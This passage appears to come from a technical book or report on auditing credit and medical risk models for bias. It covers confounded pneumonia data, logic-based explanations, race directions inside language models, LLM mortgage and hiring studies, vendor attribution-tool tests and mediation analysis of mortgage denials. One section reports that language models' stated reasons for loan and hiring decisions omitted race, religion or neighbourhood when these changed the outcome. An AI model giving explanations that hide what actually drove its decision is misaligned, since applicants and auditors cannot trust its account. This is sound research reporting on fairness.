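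Suppose that 20% of asthma patients would die without this care, 8% die with it, and 11% of other patients die. A model trained on the hospital's records would correctly predict an 8% risk of death for a patient with asthma. But if the hospital sent her home because of that prediction, her risk would rise to 20%.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as removing the asthma feature, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

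Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model, with added terms for ten pairs of features, on records of 14,199 patients from the project. It was slightly more accurate than random forests and logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that patients with these last two conditions had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but they wanted further investigation before removing those terms.

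Another curve showed a lower risk for patients with no kidney test result on record, probably because doctors rarely order the test for people who look healthy. In credit records, a blank in the income verification column might similarly mean that a loan officer already trusted the applicant.

Whether such a pattern needs fixing depends on how people will use the model. Caruana (2022) pointed out that the original pneumonia model is right for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. Insurers want to know how many patients will die under current care, while doctors need to know what would happen if that care changed.

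The same problem could arise in credit. Suppose a bank gives every borrower with an irregular income an adviser, who rearranges payments before a bad month. Of these borrowers, 5% default, but 12% would without an adviser. The default rate among all other borrowers is 7%. An additive model would show irregular income lowering the risk. The bank could use the model to estimate its losses as long as it kept the advisers. If it used the model to decide who needed an adviser, it would take advisers away from the borrowers they were helping.

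Someone at the bank would probably question this curve, because most people expect an irregular income to raise the risk. They would be less likely to question a curve that looks normal. In world A, a loan officer would see nothing strange in a curve that shows savers defaulting less, even though savings have no effect on default. Reading the model helped in the pneumonia case because the hidden cause had reversed a relationship that doctors already understood.

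Caruana noted in 2017 that collecting better data about asthma would be unethical, presumably because doctors would have to withhold care. A charity could more easily add to the savings of randomly chosen borrowers and see whether fewer of them defaulted.

### Facts that guarantee a decision

Sonna and Grastien use logic to find facts about an applicant that guarantee the model's decision. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of such facts. Everyone who shares them gets the same decision, but if any one were left out, some applicants who share the rest could get a different decision.

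Sonna and Grastien simplified a German credit dataset so that each of ten features has only two values, then trained a small neural network to classify applicants as good or bad risks. Their algorithm starts with all ten facts about an applicant and removes one. It then searches for any possible applicant who shares the remaining facts but gets a different decision. If there is one, the algorithm puts the fact back. Otherwise, it leaves the fact out and, in either case, moves on to the next.

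For Hawa, a woman the network classified as a good risk, the algorithm kept four facts: her age, her account balance, the duration of her last credit and her wish to buy a car. It removed her gender, so the network would also classify any man with the same four facts as a good risk. SHAP offers no such guarantee about other people. However, removing facts in a different order can produce a different explanation of the same decision.

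In this framework, a decision is directly biased if changing only the applicant's gender would change it. The decision about Yahya, a man with a good rating, is not directly biased. The explanation of the decision consists of his age, savings, the duration of his last credit, his wish to buy a car and his being single.

Sonna and Grastien then add background knowledge, in this case a rule they found in the dataset that no woman is both single and borrowing for a car. Under this rule, only men can match Yahya's explanation. Sonna and Grastien conclude that the network discriminates by proxy, because being single and borrowing for a car together reveal that he is a man.

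This conclusion depends on the rule, and Hawa breaks it. She is single and wants to buy a car. She also matches Yahya's age, savings and duration, so his explanation applies to her, and the network gave her the same good rating. If women like Hawa exist, his explanation doesn't apply only to men, and the finding of proxy discrimination no longer holds.

The definition also requires a proxy to reveal group membership with certainty, at least in some context. In the earlier example of a lender that approves only people with ample savings, the protected group made up 62% of low savers. Low savings alone would not count as a proxy under this definition, even though savings created a large approval gap. Most proxies in credit data presumably also indicate group membership only with some probability.

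In the framework, fairness is a separate question from bias, and it depends on how the network would treat a woman whose "aptitude" equals Yahya's. Sonna and Grastien assume that age, job, housing, savings, credit amount and duration mean the same for both genders, while loan purpose and marital status may not. They match Yahya's explanation with one for a woman of the same age, savings and duration who is not single. The network would also rate her a good risk, so they judge the decision about Yahya biased but fair.

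The loan records don't show that these two people have equal aptitude. The researchers assumed it when they decided which features could differ between the groups. If women had lower savings because employers underpaid them, an analyst might add savings to those features. The analyst would then need evidence about wages and repayment to say what amount of savings for a woman corresponds to a given amount for a man.

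### Finding race inside a language model

Language models can make lending or hiring decisions by reading an application as text. Lenders don't normally use them this way, and language models usually predict default less accurately than established models when the data are in tables. But researchers can examine and change a language model's internal calculations to investigate whether it has inferred an applicant's race.

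A language model represents text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates in a series of layers. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran models on short invented descriptions of people, some Black and some White. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. They then rescaled the difference to get a direction $u$ that represents race. They found a direction for gender the same way.

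An applicant's position along this direction is $\langle v, u\rangle$, where $v$ is the list of activations. If $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions, the correction for race is

$$v' = v - (\langle v,u\rangle - b)\,u.$$

Suppose the average position is 1 for one group and 3 for the other, so $b$ is 2. The edit moves an applicant at 2.7, and everyone else, to 2 and leaves the rest of their activations unchanged. Karvonen and Marks applied it to every piece of text at every layer.

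They tested the correction on hiring decisions. Four openly available models had racial gaps in interview rates of less than 2 percentage points when given simple prompts that told them not to discriminate. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and culture, gaps appeared in these models and in commercial ones. The largest was 12 points, and the gaps consistently favoured Black and female candidates. In the open models, the correction usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. It also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

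The models also favoured candidates whose résumés mentioned historically Black colleges. The researchers had derived their correction from other signals of race, such as names, but it reduced this gap too. This is good evidence that the models were treating the colleges as signs of race.

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, looked for race in a different way. They searched for a part of the activations that they could copy from one applicant to another with the same effect on the decision as swapping the applicants' names. In Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, the best part they found had the right effect in 85% of tests on university admissions. They then replaced this part of each applicant's activations with an average across races. The acceptance rates were:

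| | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58% | 50% | 52% | 62% |
| After averaging | 60% | 63% | 62% | 58% |

The average spread between decisions for equally qualified applicants of different races fell by 57%, and by 38% in a similar hiring task. The gap between Black and White applicants shrank from 12 points to 5 but reversed direction.

Averaging worked better than instructions. When Nguyen and Tan told Gemma not to discriminate in hiring, the spread more than doubled, and some other instructions made it reject every applicant.

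The correction did not always transfer to new formats. When the researchers presented the admissions profiles as bulleted lists instead of prose, the correction cut the overall acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%. The part they had identified spanned 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, so it probably encoded more than race. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and a single direction for race at each layer, which may be why their correction transferred better.

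### Mortgage decisions

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, asked five language models to set interest rates for 197 simulated mortgage applicants. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, the models charged Black applicants 5 to 32 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more on average than White applicants with the same finances. For comparison, the researchers cite estimates that minority borrowers in the United States pay about 7 to 8 basis points more after adjusting for recorded risk.

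They then replaced race with a university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, where very few students are Black. The gaps fell to between 1 and 16 basis points. In one of the models, the universities' names aligned strongly with the direction for race. But almost all Brigham Young students belong to the Mormon church, so religion may also have affected the rates.

Cook and Kazinnik reduced the gaps by a third on average, and by up to 70%, by pushing the activations along the race direction. But they applied this correction to only one group's applications at a time. A lender doing the same would need to know each applicant's race and would be treating applicants differently because of it. Karvonen and Marks avoid this problem by applying the same formula to everyone.

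A model can also contain information about race that has no obvious effect on its decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or White. The model approved 27.13% of applications with Black names and 27.27% with White names, but the average difference between the two groups' activations grew through most of its layers.

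To test whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers added multiples of it to the activations for 32 approved applicants with White names. Adding 40 times the difference in some of the middle layers turned almost all the approvals into denials. Subtracting multiples of it from the activations for applicants with Black names had little effect. In another model, Qwen 2.5, decisions about applicants with Black names were easier to change than those about applicants with White names.

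A change of 40 times the normal difference is far larger than an applicant's name would produce, so this experiment shows that the information can affect decisions, not that it normally does. As a check, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the test with differences between names from the same racial group, which changed far fewer decisions. Those differences were also much smaller to begin with, which may explain part of the result.

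Even so, equal approval rates in one test are limited evidence that a model is fair. Karvonen and Marks found that adding realistic details could create gaps between groups in models that had seemed fair.

Tripathy and Buckmann also tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features in the hope that each will match a recognisable concept. They found no feature for race, so an auditor who used only this tool might wrongly conclude that the model had no information about race. The methods that did find race started from examples labelled by race. They therefore require someone to know what to look for, as do the concept methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested on planted tags.

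### The reasons models give

A language model can also write an explanation of its decision, but the explanation may leave out a factor that changed the outcome. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's apparent race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. None of the model's written reasoning cited race or gender as a factor.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found a similar problem with loans. They added a sentence about the applicant's religion to 2,500 applications without changing the financial details. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the religion changed the decision, the model cited it as a reason only 12.4% of the time. In one case, the model treated an applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version of his application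 and as outweighed by his creditworthiness in the other.

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) started with 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had denied, all from neighbourhoods with large minority populations. They copied each application and replaced the neighbourhood's minority share and relative income with those of a mostly White neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Three of four language models denied the originals significantly more often than the copies in most comparisons. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the copies.

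The fourth model, Mistral 7B, made almost the same decisions for both versions. But when it denied both, it usually gave more reasons for denying the one from the minority neighbourhood. The models had to choose from nine standard reasons, such as debt-to-income ratio and credit history, and neighbourhood was not on the list. A change in neighbourhood could therefore appear as an extra financial reason for denial. Instructions to ignore neighbourhood demographics did not consistently reduce the gaps.

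If a lender copied a model's stated reasons into an adverse action notice, the notice could omit a factor that decided the case. Agarwal et al. and Arcuschin et al. detected the influence of neighbourhood and religion by changing those details and rerunning the model. This is a more reliable test than reading the model's stated reasons.

### Why group membership predicts default

These experiments show that a model can represent race and that changing the representation can change a decision, but not how the model came to associate race with credit. Cook and Kazinnik suggest that a language model might learn the association from prejudiced text or from real statistical links between race and credit outcomes. They see signs of prejudice in their results but acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate the two.

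Even complete knowledge of a model's internals would not settle this. Suppose a lender in world A or world C trains a model that infers group membership from an applicant's file and, as before, adds 0.18 to the predicted default index of the protected group. An auditor could find the model's internal direction for group membership and set every applicant's value along it to the midpoint. In both worlds, the predicted gap would fall from 0.50 to 0.32, but the actual gap would remain 0.50.

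The auditor would need to look at the borrowers' loans and neighbourhoods to find out whether the 0.18 came from disinvestment or from discriminatory interest rates.

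## Tests of attribution tools on credit data

A credit bureau's file on one borrower can hold hundreds of overlapping features, such as late payments counted over different periods. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), Blattner, Stark and colleagues tested explanation tools on models trained with such files. Stanford researchers collaborated on the work with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group. Seven companies that sell software to lenders took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers also ran open-source versions of SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. They did not reveal which company got which result, and the companies have presumably changed their products since 2023.

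### The data and the models

The data came from one of the three main US credit bureaus and covered 2009 to 2017. The researchers selected more than 600,000 people who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. They trained models to predict whether an applicant would fall seriously behind on a card, have card debt written off or go bankrupt within two years of opening the new account. The 652 features included measures such as missed payments, balances and credit limits, but not income, location or a credit score.

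The researchers built four baseline models. XGBoost is a widely used program for training gradient-boosted trees. AUC is the probability that a model gives a random defaulter a higher predicted risk than a random non-defaulter. To calculate the adverse impact ratio, the researchers set each model's cutoff so that the predicted default rate among approved applicants was 5%.

| Model | Features | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
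|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| XGBoost | 652 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Large neural network | 652 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The two larger models were more accurate and had smaller gaps. Blattner and colleagues warn that lenders may find the opposite, because their own simple models, unlike those tested here, have gone through decades of revision and fairness reviews.

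The bureau's records did not include race, so the researchers inferred it from names and addresses. They compared people they classified as Black or Hispanic with those they classified as non-Hispanic white. Inferring race this way is more likely to misclassify people whose neighbours mostly belong to another group, so the measured gap is partly a gap between neighbourhoods.

The bureau also required the researchers to hide some feature names from the companies, so nobody could test how well the tools' output translates into the reasons lenders print in adverse action notices. The study covers only the earlier step of finding the features that mattered to the model.

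The researchers compared the features each tool picked with features picked at random and with features closely correlated with the tool's choices, because they had not planted any bias to check the tools against. A tool that beats random choice has found something relevant to the model, but it may have missed something more important.

### Reasons for individual rejections

The researchers drew 3,000 applicants with a predicted risk above 10% under the XGBoost model and treated them as rejected. Each tool returned four features to explain each rejection.

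In one test, the researchers looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on those four features. If the model accepted this similar applicant, something other than the four features must have mattered. In another test, they changed the four features in the applicant's favour, where possible, and left everything else alone. For the more complex models, the average results were:

| How the tool chose four features | Similar applicants accepted | Change in predicted risk | Rejected applicants who then passed |
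|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

SHAP did well here only when the tool selected the features that had raised the applicant's risk the most. Two other tools ranked features by the absolute size of their SHAP values, so they could list a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for rejecting her. With these two tools, the model accepted 15% to 24% of the similar applicants.

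The two tests give different impressions of the best tools because credit features are correlated. Someone who matches a rejected applicant on four features will also resemble her on many others, so the model usually rejects that person too. When the researchers changed only the four features, the model still rejected most applicants because of the rest of their files.

The tools often gave different reasons. Pairs of tools that used the largest positive SHAP values had an average of 1.8 of the four features in common for the complex models and 2.4 for logistic regression. The tools were explaining the same model's prediction for the same person, so these differences did not come from retraining, unlike the flips that Caraker and colleagues measured. Some differences were minor. For example, one tool might list payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late. When the researchers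 grouped features by what they described, the average overlap rose to 2.3 of four for the complex models and 2.7 for logistic regression.

FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a summary for policymakers, suggests that grouping matters more as models get larger, because any four of several hundred features explain little by themselves. But grouping does not capture combinations of features. Suppose late mortgage payments raise predicted risk much more for someone who owes $200,000 than for someone who owes $50,000. The lender could tell the applicant in a notice that the combination mattered, but FinRegLab points out that she might then pay down her mortgage and fall behind on another loan.

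### Paths to approval

The researchers also asked the companies to find changes that would get each rejected applicant approved within a year. They told the companies which features could change in that time, in which direction, and how much they usually changed.

For the XGBoost model, the suggested changes were enough to get only 36% of applicants approved on average. The most successful method got 98% approved, but it suggested an average of 235 changes per person, and 28% of these were outside the range that the researchers had observed over a year. Successful changes were easier to find for logistic regression, where one method got everyone approved with four changes each, but 52% of those changes were outside the observed range. The changes that two companies suggested to the same person typically had no features in common.

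Some of these applicants were so far above the cutoff that they may have had no realistic way to get below it. The companies also had no information about how changing one feature would affect others. For example, someone who is told to reduce her card balances might take out a personal loan to do it, and her score might hardly improve. Blattner and colleagues conclude that advice of this kind probably requires knowledge of causal relationships, which "cannot be learned from the data alone".

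### Finding the features behind a group gap

For the fair lending tests, each tool listed the ten features that contributed most to the gap between the groups. The tools used different methods, including these:

- Some tools calculated each feature's average SHAP value in each group and ranked features by the difference. Because of the adding-up property, these differences sum to the gap in average predictions.
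- One tool trained a second model to predict group membership. It then multiplied each feature's SHAP importance in that model by its importance in the credit model.
- One tool looked only for features that predict group membership and ignored the credit model.
- Two tools removed or replaced a feature's extreme values, without retraining the model, and measured how much the gap changed.

The researchers checked these lists with a reweighting test. Suppose a tool flags the number of past bankruptcies, and the minority group has more of them. They add more white applicants with bankruptcies to the sample until both groups have the same distribution of bankruptcies, then recalculate the adverse impact ratio with the same model. If bankruptcies contribute a lot to the gap, the ratio should rise.

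The average increases in the ratio, at a 10% cutoff, were:

| Model | One flagged feature | One random feature | Three flagged features | Three random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Small neural network | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| XGBoost | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Large neural network | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

The tools were clearly better than random choice for the larger models. They were only modestly better for the smaller ones, probably because a feature picked at random from only 44, all selected for their ability to predict default, is likely to be important anyway.

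Tools that used SHAP importance beat the random choice in 98% of the tests with one feature, and the two that used LIME or permutation importance did so in 88%. For the three tools that used no importance measure, the results table gives 19%, but the accompanying text gives about half. A feature can reveal a lot about race and still contribute almost nothing to the gap if the credit model hardly uses it, so a tool that doesn't measure how much the model uses each feature can easily flag the wrong ones.

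In a perturbation test, the researchers changed all ten flagged features in the direction that should help minority applicants and left the others unchanged. They also measured the standardised mean difference, the gap between the groups' average predictions divided by the standard deviation of the predictions. For logistic regression, the changes reduced this measure from 0.57 to 0.05 on average and raised the adverse impact ratio from 0.57 to 0.84. For XGBoost, they reduced the standardised mean difference only from 0.57 to 0.51, and the adverse impact ratio got worse, falling from 0.63 to 0.51. The ratio improved for only 4% of the tools' XGBoost lists.

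The study's summary says that changing the flagged features "sizably" reduces disparities, but this overstates the XGBoost results. One difficulty is that the same change can move XGBoost's predictions in opposite directions for different applicants, so the researchers could not always tell whether raising or lowering a feature would help. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attributions often cannot show this.

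### Why the two tests disagree

Suppose a model's risk score is the average of ten late-payment features. Within each group, every feature has a standard deviation of 1 and every pair of features has a correlation of 0.8. The protected group's mean is 0.5 higher on each feature, so its mean score is also 0.5 higher.

If we lower one feature by 0.5 for everyone in the protected group, the gap in the score shrinks only to 0.45, because the other nine features stay the same. If we instead reweight the comparison group until that feature has the same distribution in both groups, the comparison group's averages on the other nine rise by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 each. This leaves a gap of 0.1 on each of those nine features, so the gap in the score falls to 0.09.

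A large improvement in the reweighting test therefore means that the feature and everything correlated with it together account for most of the gap, not that the feature does so alone. FinRegLab similarly warns that treating one feature in a correlated cluster as the only driver of a model's behaviour is probably incomplete.

The correlated variables can include ones the lender never recorded. In the earlier example of 2,000 borrowers, the lender did not record neighbourhood and based approvals only on savings, which had no effect on default. It approved 62% of the comparison group and 38% of the protected group. If we reweight the comparison group to have the same savings as the protected group, the lender approves 38% of both, so savings pass the test. The reweighted comparison group has a default rate of 11.4%, up from 9.5%, because people from disinvested neighbourhoods now have more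 weight in it. The protected group's default rate is still 15.5%, and raising its savings would not lower that rate.

Blattner and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot confirm whether the flagged features are the most important ones "in actually causing defaults or disparities".

### How far the tools agreed about gaps

The three tools that did best in the fair lending tests agreed on an average of 7.7 of the ten features for the simple models and 5.7 for the complex ones. Grouping features by what they described raised the average for the complex models to 6.8.

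Agreement was much lower across all the tools that used SHAP. For the complex models, pairs of these tools shared an average of 2.1 features out of ten, or 3.6 after grouping. An auditor therefore can't assume that two vendors' SHAP tools would flag the same features, even for the same model. The tools combine SHAP values with information about group membership in different ways, which affects the features they flag.

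When the researchers grouped features only by type of loan product, agreement among these tools rose to 7.2 out of ten. But there were only four types, so two tools could count as agreeing on "credit card" features when one had flagged missed payments and the other credit limits.

### Dropping features or searching for another model

Lenders have often tried to reduce a gap by finding and removing the features that contribute most to it. Blattner and colleagues asked the companies for alternative models with smaller gaps and similar accuracy. US law may require lenders to consider such models. Two companies recommended dropping the features they had flagged, and another suggested giving some training records more weight than others.

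Three methods searched for alternatives automatically. The researchers built one of these themselves, which trained models to keep the sum

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{group gap}$$

as small as possible. A larger $\lambda$ gives more priority to a small gap, so varying it produces a range of models to choose from. A company's method combined this approach with adversarial debiasing, in which a second model analyses disparities in the credit model during training and provides feedback to reduce them. The other company's method tried many combinations of features and settings without using group membership, so that someone else could then compare the gaps of the resulting models.

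For the XGBoost model, one of the two recommendations to drop features narrowed the gap but made the model much less accurate, and the other reduced accuracy without narrowing the gap. Reweighting the records had almost no effect.

The automated searches did much better. At a 20% cutoff, the original models approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of white applicants. The alternatives with the smallest gaps raised the approval rate for minority applicants by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points, and for white applicants by 2, 0 and 8 points. In general, an increase of about 0.10 in the adverse impact ratio came with a drop of about 0.025 in AUC.

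These alternatives also approved more people who later defaulted. The study reports that false approvals of minority applicants rose by 7, 8 and 16 percentage points. But its error rates are hard to interpret. Under one alternative, wrongful rejections of minority applicants reportedly fell by 23 points, which is more than the starting rate of about 20%. It is safer to conclude that false approvals rose than to rely on the exact size of the increases.

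Part of the largest increase in approvals may also have come from lower predictions for everyone, since white approvals rose too. A lender could get a similar effect by raising the cutoff. In the original models, a cutoff of 30% to 40% was enough to bring the adverse impact ratio to about 0.8. But the automated searches also did well on the standardised mean difference, which does not depend on a cutoff, so leniency is not the whole explanation. Each search seemed to do best on the fairness measure it targeted.

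### Why dropping features works badly

In the example with ten late-payment features, suppose the average of all ten is the best available predictor of default. If the lender drops one feature and retrains the model, almost all of its weight shifts to the other nine. The group gap stays at about 0.5, because the protected group is also 0.5 higher on each of the remaining features.

Dropping a feature that has no close substitutes can narrow the gap, but at a high price. Suppose late payments and recent credit applications are unrelated within each group, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the best model gives each a weight of 0.5. The protected group is higher by 0.5 on late payments and by 0.1 on credit applications, so the gap in the score is 0.30. We can compare two ways of reducing it:

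| Change to the model | Group gap | Added mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0 |
| Shift 0.1 of the weight from late payments to credit applications | 0.26 | about 0.02 |
| Drop late payments | 0.05 | about 0.25 |

For each unit of gap removed, the shift reduces accuracy about half as much as dropping the feature does, and smaller shifts reduce it even less. An automated search can make many small shifts like this across hundreds of features, whereas a feature can't be partly dropped.

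Some details of the study make the comparison less decisive. Only two companies recommended dropping features from the baseline models, so another choice of features might have worked better. When the researchers replaced the dropped features in the logistic regression models with new ones, some of the models improved. One company also dropped features from its own model, which narrowed the gap as measured by the adverse impact ratio but not by the standardised mean difference.

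In a later interview study, *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), one practitioner described adversarial methods as "way more impactful than the old drop-one analysis". That is one person's experience, but it fits the results on the bureau data.

The automated alternatives kept most of their advantage when the researchers tested them on a second sample, from areas with more Black and Hispanic households. In that sample, 28% of applicants belonged to the minority group, compared with about 20% in the first. Gaps grew and accuracy fell for all the models, including the alternatives.

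An auditor who finds such an alternative learns that the lender could narrow the gap with a known loss of accuracy. Finding it does not require an explanation of the original model and does not show where the gap came from.

### Reading racial bias from SHAP values

Some researchers use SHAP to look for social bias, and add outside data to interpret the results. In an early example, *An experiment on the mechanisms of racial bias in ML-based credit scoring*, Vilarino and Vicente (2020) used data on 98,698 people in Brazil to train an XGBoost model that predicted default from ten features, including age, payment history and the first three digits of the postal code. The data did not include race.

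For most of the important features, higher values always raised or always lowered the predicted risk. Postal code did not follow this pattern, so the researchers mapped its average SHAP value in each postal region and compared the map with the 2010 census. The share of a region's residents who did not identify as white had a correlation of 0.83 with the region's average SHAP value for postal code, but only 0.48 with its average predicted risk.

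SHAP was useful here because it separated the contribution of location from the rest of the prediction. Average predictions by region had a much weaker connection with race.

The researchers then changed the postal codes of people in São Paulo state, where 36% of residents did not identify as white, to one in Bahia, where 78% did not. Their credit scores fell in 99.8% of cases. This is direct evidence that the model scored otherwise identical applicants differently because of where they lived. The researchers could have found this without SHAP by running the model once with each postal code.

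Vilarino and Vicente also replaced the postal code with the region's non-white share and retrained the model. Its accuracy and error rates were almost identical to the original model's at every cutoff. This suggests that the postal code gave the model little useful information beyond racial composition, although they accept that the similarity could have other causes. For example, average income in each region might have worked equally well if richer regions were also whiter.

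The link to race came from the census, and it concerns regions, not individual applicants. The experiment gives a lender a strong reason to question its use of postal codes, but it does not show why people in some regions default more often.

### Reading gender bias from SHAP values

A more recent study, *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari, 2026), makes stronger claims about social causes. It used a public dataset of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, which records their gender, age, education, marital status, credit limits, bills and payments. By the researchers' count, about a quarter of the customers defaulted.

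They trained logistic regression and XGBoost models in twelve configurations, using three ways of correcting for the smaller number of defaults, with and without demographic features. Accuracy was between 76% and 78%, while predicting that nobody would default would have been right about 75% of the time. All twelve configurations passed three standard fairness tests. The ratio of favourable outcomes between men and women was close to 1, reaching 0.99 in one configuration, and differences in outcomes and error rates were close to zero.

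Navya and colleagues argue that the models were nevertheless biased in ways these tests could not detect. They support this with three further analyses.

They first scaled the SHAP values to compare how much each feature contributed to the predictions. In the models with demographic features, those features outranked every financial one, and marital status had a share of up to 0.195. In the purely financial models, the most recent repayment status was usually the most important feature. Its share ranged from 0.13 to 0.29 in the four configurations they report, compared with 0.02 to 0.11 for the credit limit. The credit limit was among the least important features listed in one of the four, although they call it a dominant factor.

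They then compared SHAP values for men and women. The differences were statistically significant for education (t = 2.4), marital status (t = −2.1) and age (t = −7.0). A t-statistic measures how confident we can be that a difference exists, which depends on the number of people as well as the size of the difference. If the test used all 30,000 customers, the result for age would correspond to a difference of only about 0.08 standard deviations.

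Navya and colleagues take these differences to mean that the models use different reasoning for men and women. But a model without gender as an input treats a man and a woman identically if their other features match. Average SHAP values can still differ by gender if, for example, the women in the data are younger.

The best model trained to predict gender from the other features had an AUC of 0.65, where 0.5 would be guessing. Models with age and marital status did better than those with only financial features. In the latter, credit limits and recent bills contributed a lot to the predictions, but the reported shares do not show whether men or women had higher limits.

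The study's conclusions therefore have different kinds of support:

| Conclusion | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The financial models relied heavily on recent repayment status | SHAP |
| Average attributions to age, education and marital status differed between men and women | SHAP and the recorded gender of each customer |
| Other features carry some information about gender | Models trained on recorded gender |
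| Credit limits reflect family background and past disadvantage | The researchers' interpretation |
| The models discriminate against women despite passing the fairness tests | The researchers' interpretation |

The other features are therefore at least weak proxies for gender, but a proxy does not have to produce a gap. One feature may lower women's scores while another raises them, or the credit model may give the proxy little weight. In this study, the gaps were close to zero.

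Equal outcomes can also be unfair. If women repaid more reliably than men with similar files, a model that approved both at the same rate could be denying some women credit they deserved. An auditor could check for this by comparing men's and women's actual default rates at the same predicted risk, a comparison that SHAP values do not provide.

The claim about credit limits may well be true. A limit can depend on income, family finances and a long history with a bank, as the researchers say. But the dataset contains no information about family background or how the banks set their limits. To test the claim, researchers would need to know what limits men and women with the same income and repayment history received, and why incomes and repayment histories differed between men and women.

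## What lending records show about structural causes

US mortgage records allow a closer look at social causes than the Taiwanese credit card data do. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, lenders report whether they approved each application, along with the applicant's race, income and debt ratio. Researchers have used these reports to estimate how much of the racial gap in denials comes through applicants' finances. Their estimates depend on what they assume about causes missing from the reports.

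### Splitting a denial gap in two

Rajamanickam analysed 89,465 applications for home purchase loans in New York State in 2022. Lenders denied 9.5% of the 82,721 white applicants and 17.0% of the 6,744 Black applicants. These are lenders' own decisions, so the results do not describe any particular credit model.

The study uses mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the routes it takes. It uses the graph described earlier, in which unrecorded causes such as inherited wealth affect both finances and denial. $A$ is race (1 for Black applicants and 0 for white ones) and $Y$ is denial. The four financial features, $M$, are the debt-to-income ratio, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, income and credit score. Facts about the neighbourhood and the loan, $W$, come before all of these.

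Write $M(a)$ for the finances an applicant would have if her race were $a$, and $Y(a, m)$ for the decision she would get with race $a$ and finances $m$. The natural direct and indirect effects are

$$\text{NDE} = E[Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0))], \qquad \text{NIE} = E[Y(1, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0))].$$

The direct effect is how much the chance of denial changes when the applicant's race changes but her finances stay as they would have been if she were white. The indirect effect is how much it changes when only her finances change. The two add up to the total effect of race on denial.

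Nobody can observe how a lender would treat a Black applicant who had the finances she would have had if she were white. Zhou and Wodtke (2025) explain in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* that to estimate such quantities, researchers must assume that no unrecorded factor affects both race and finances, both race and denial, or both finances and denial. They must also assume that race does not affect any common cause of finances and denial, even a recorded one. Inherited wealth probably violates both assumptions.

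Rajamanickam therefore estimates interventional effects. These replace the finances an applicant would have had with a random draw from the finances of other applicants with the same $W$. If $M_0$ is a draw from white applicants and $M_1$ a draw from Black applicants, then

$$\text{IDE} = E[Y(1, M_0) - Y(0, M_0)], \qquad \text{IIE} = E[Y(1, M_1)] - E[Y(1, M_0)].$$

Let $\mu(a, m, w)$ be the recorded denial rate for applicants with race $a$, finances $m$ and background $w$. The study calculates the two effects as

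$$\text{IDE} = \sum_{w}\sum_{m} [\mu(1,m,w) - \mu(0,m,w)]\,P(m \mid A=0, w)\,P(w),$$

$$\text{IIE} = \sum_{w}\sum_{m} \mu(1,m,w)\,[P(m \mid A=1, w) - P(m \mid A=0, w)]\,P(w).$$

The first formula compares the denial rates of Black and white applicants with the same finances. The second keeps Black applicants' denial rates at each level of finances and asks how much their overall rate would fall if their finances were distributed like white applicants'. From a random sample of 30,000 applications, the study obtained these estimates:

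| Quantity | Percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total gap, adjusted for neighbourhood | 7.9 | |
| Direct effect | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Indirect effect | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |
| – through the debt-to-income ratio | 2.4 | |
| – through credit score | 1.6 | |
| – through income | 1.4 | |
| – through the loan's size relative to the home's value | 0.7 | |

These are all point estimates. Rajamanickam also interprets the 1.9 as a lower bound on the natural direct effect, and therefore on direct discrimination, and the 6.1 as an upper bound on the natural indirect effect. Even if that were right, after accounting for sampling error, the data would only support a lower bound of about 0.1 on the direct effect.

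### Unrecorded causes of finances and denials

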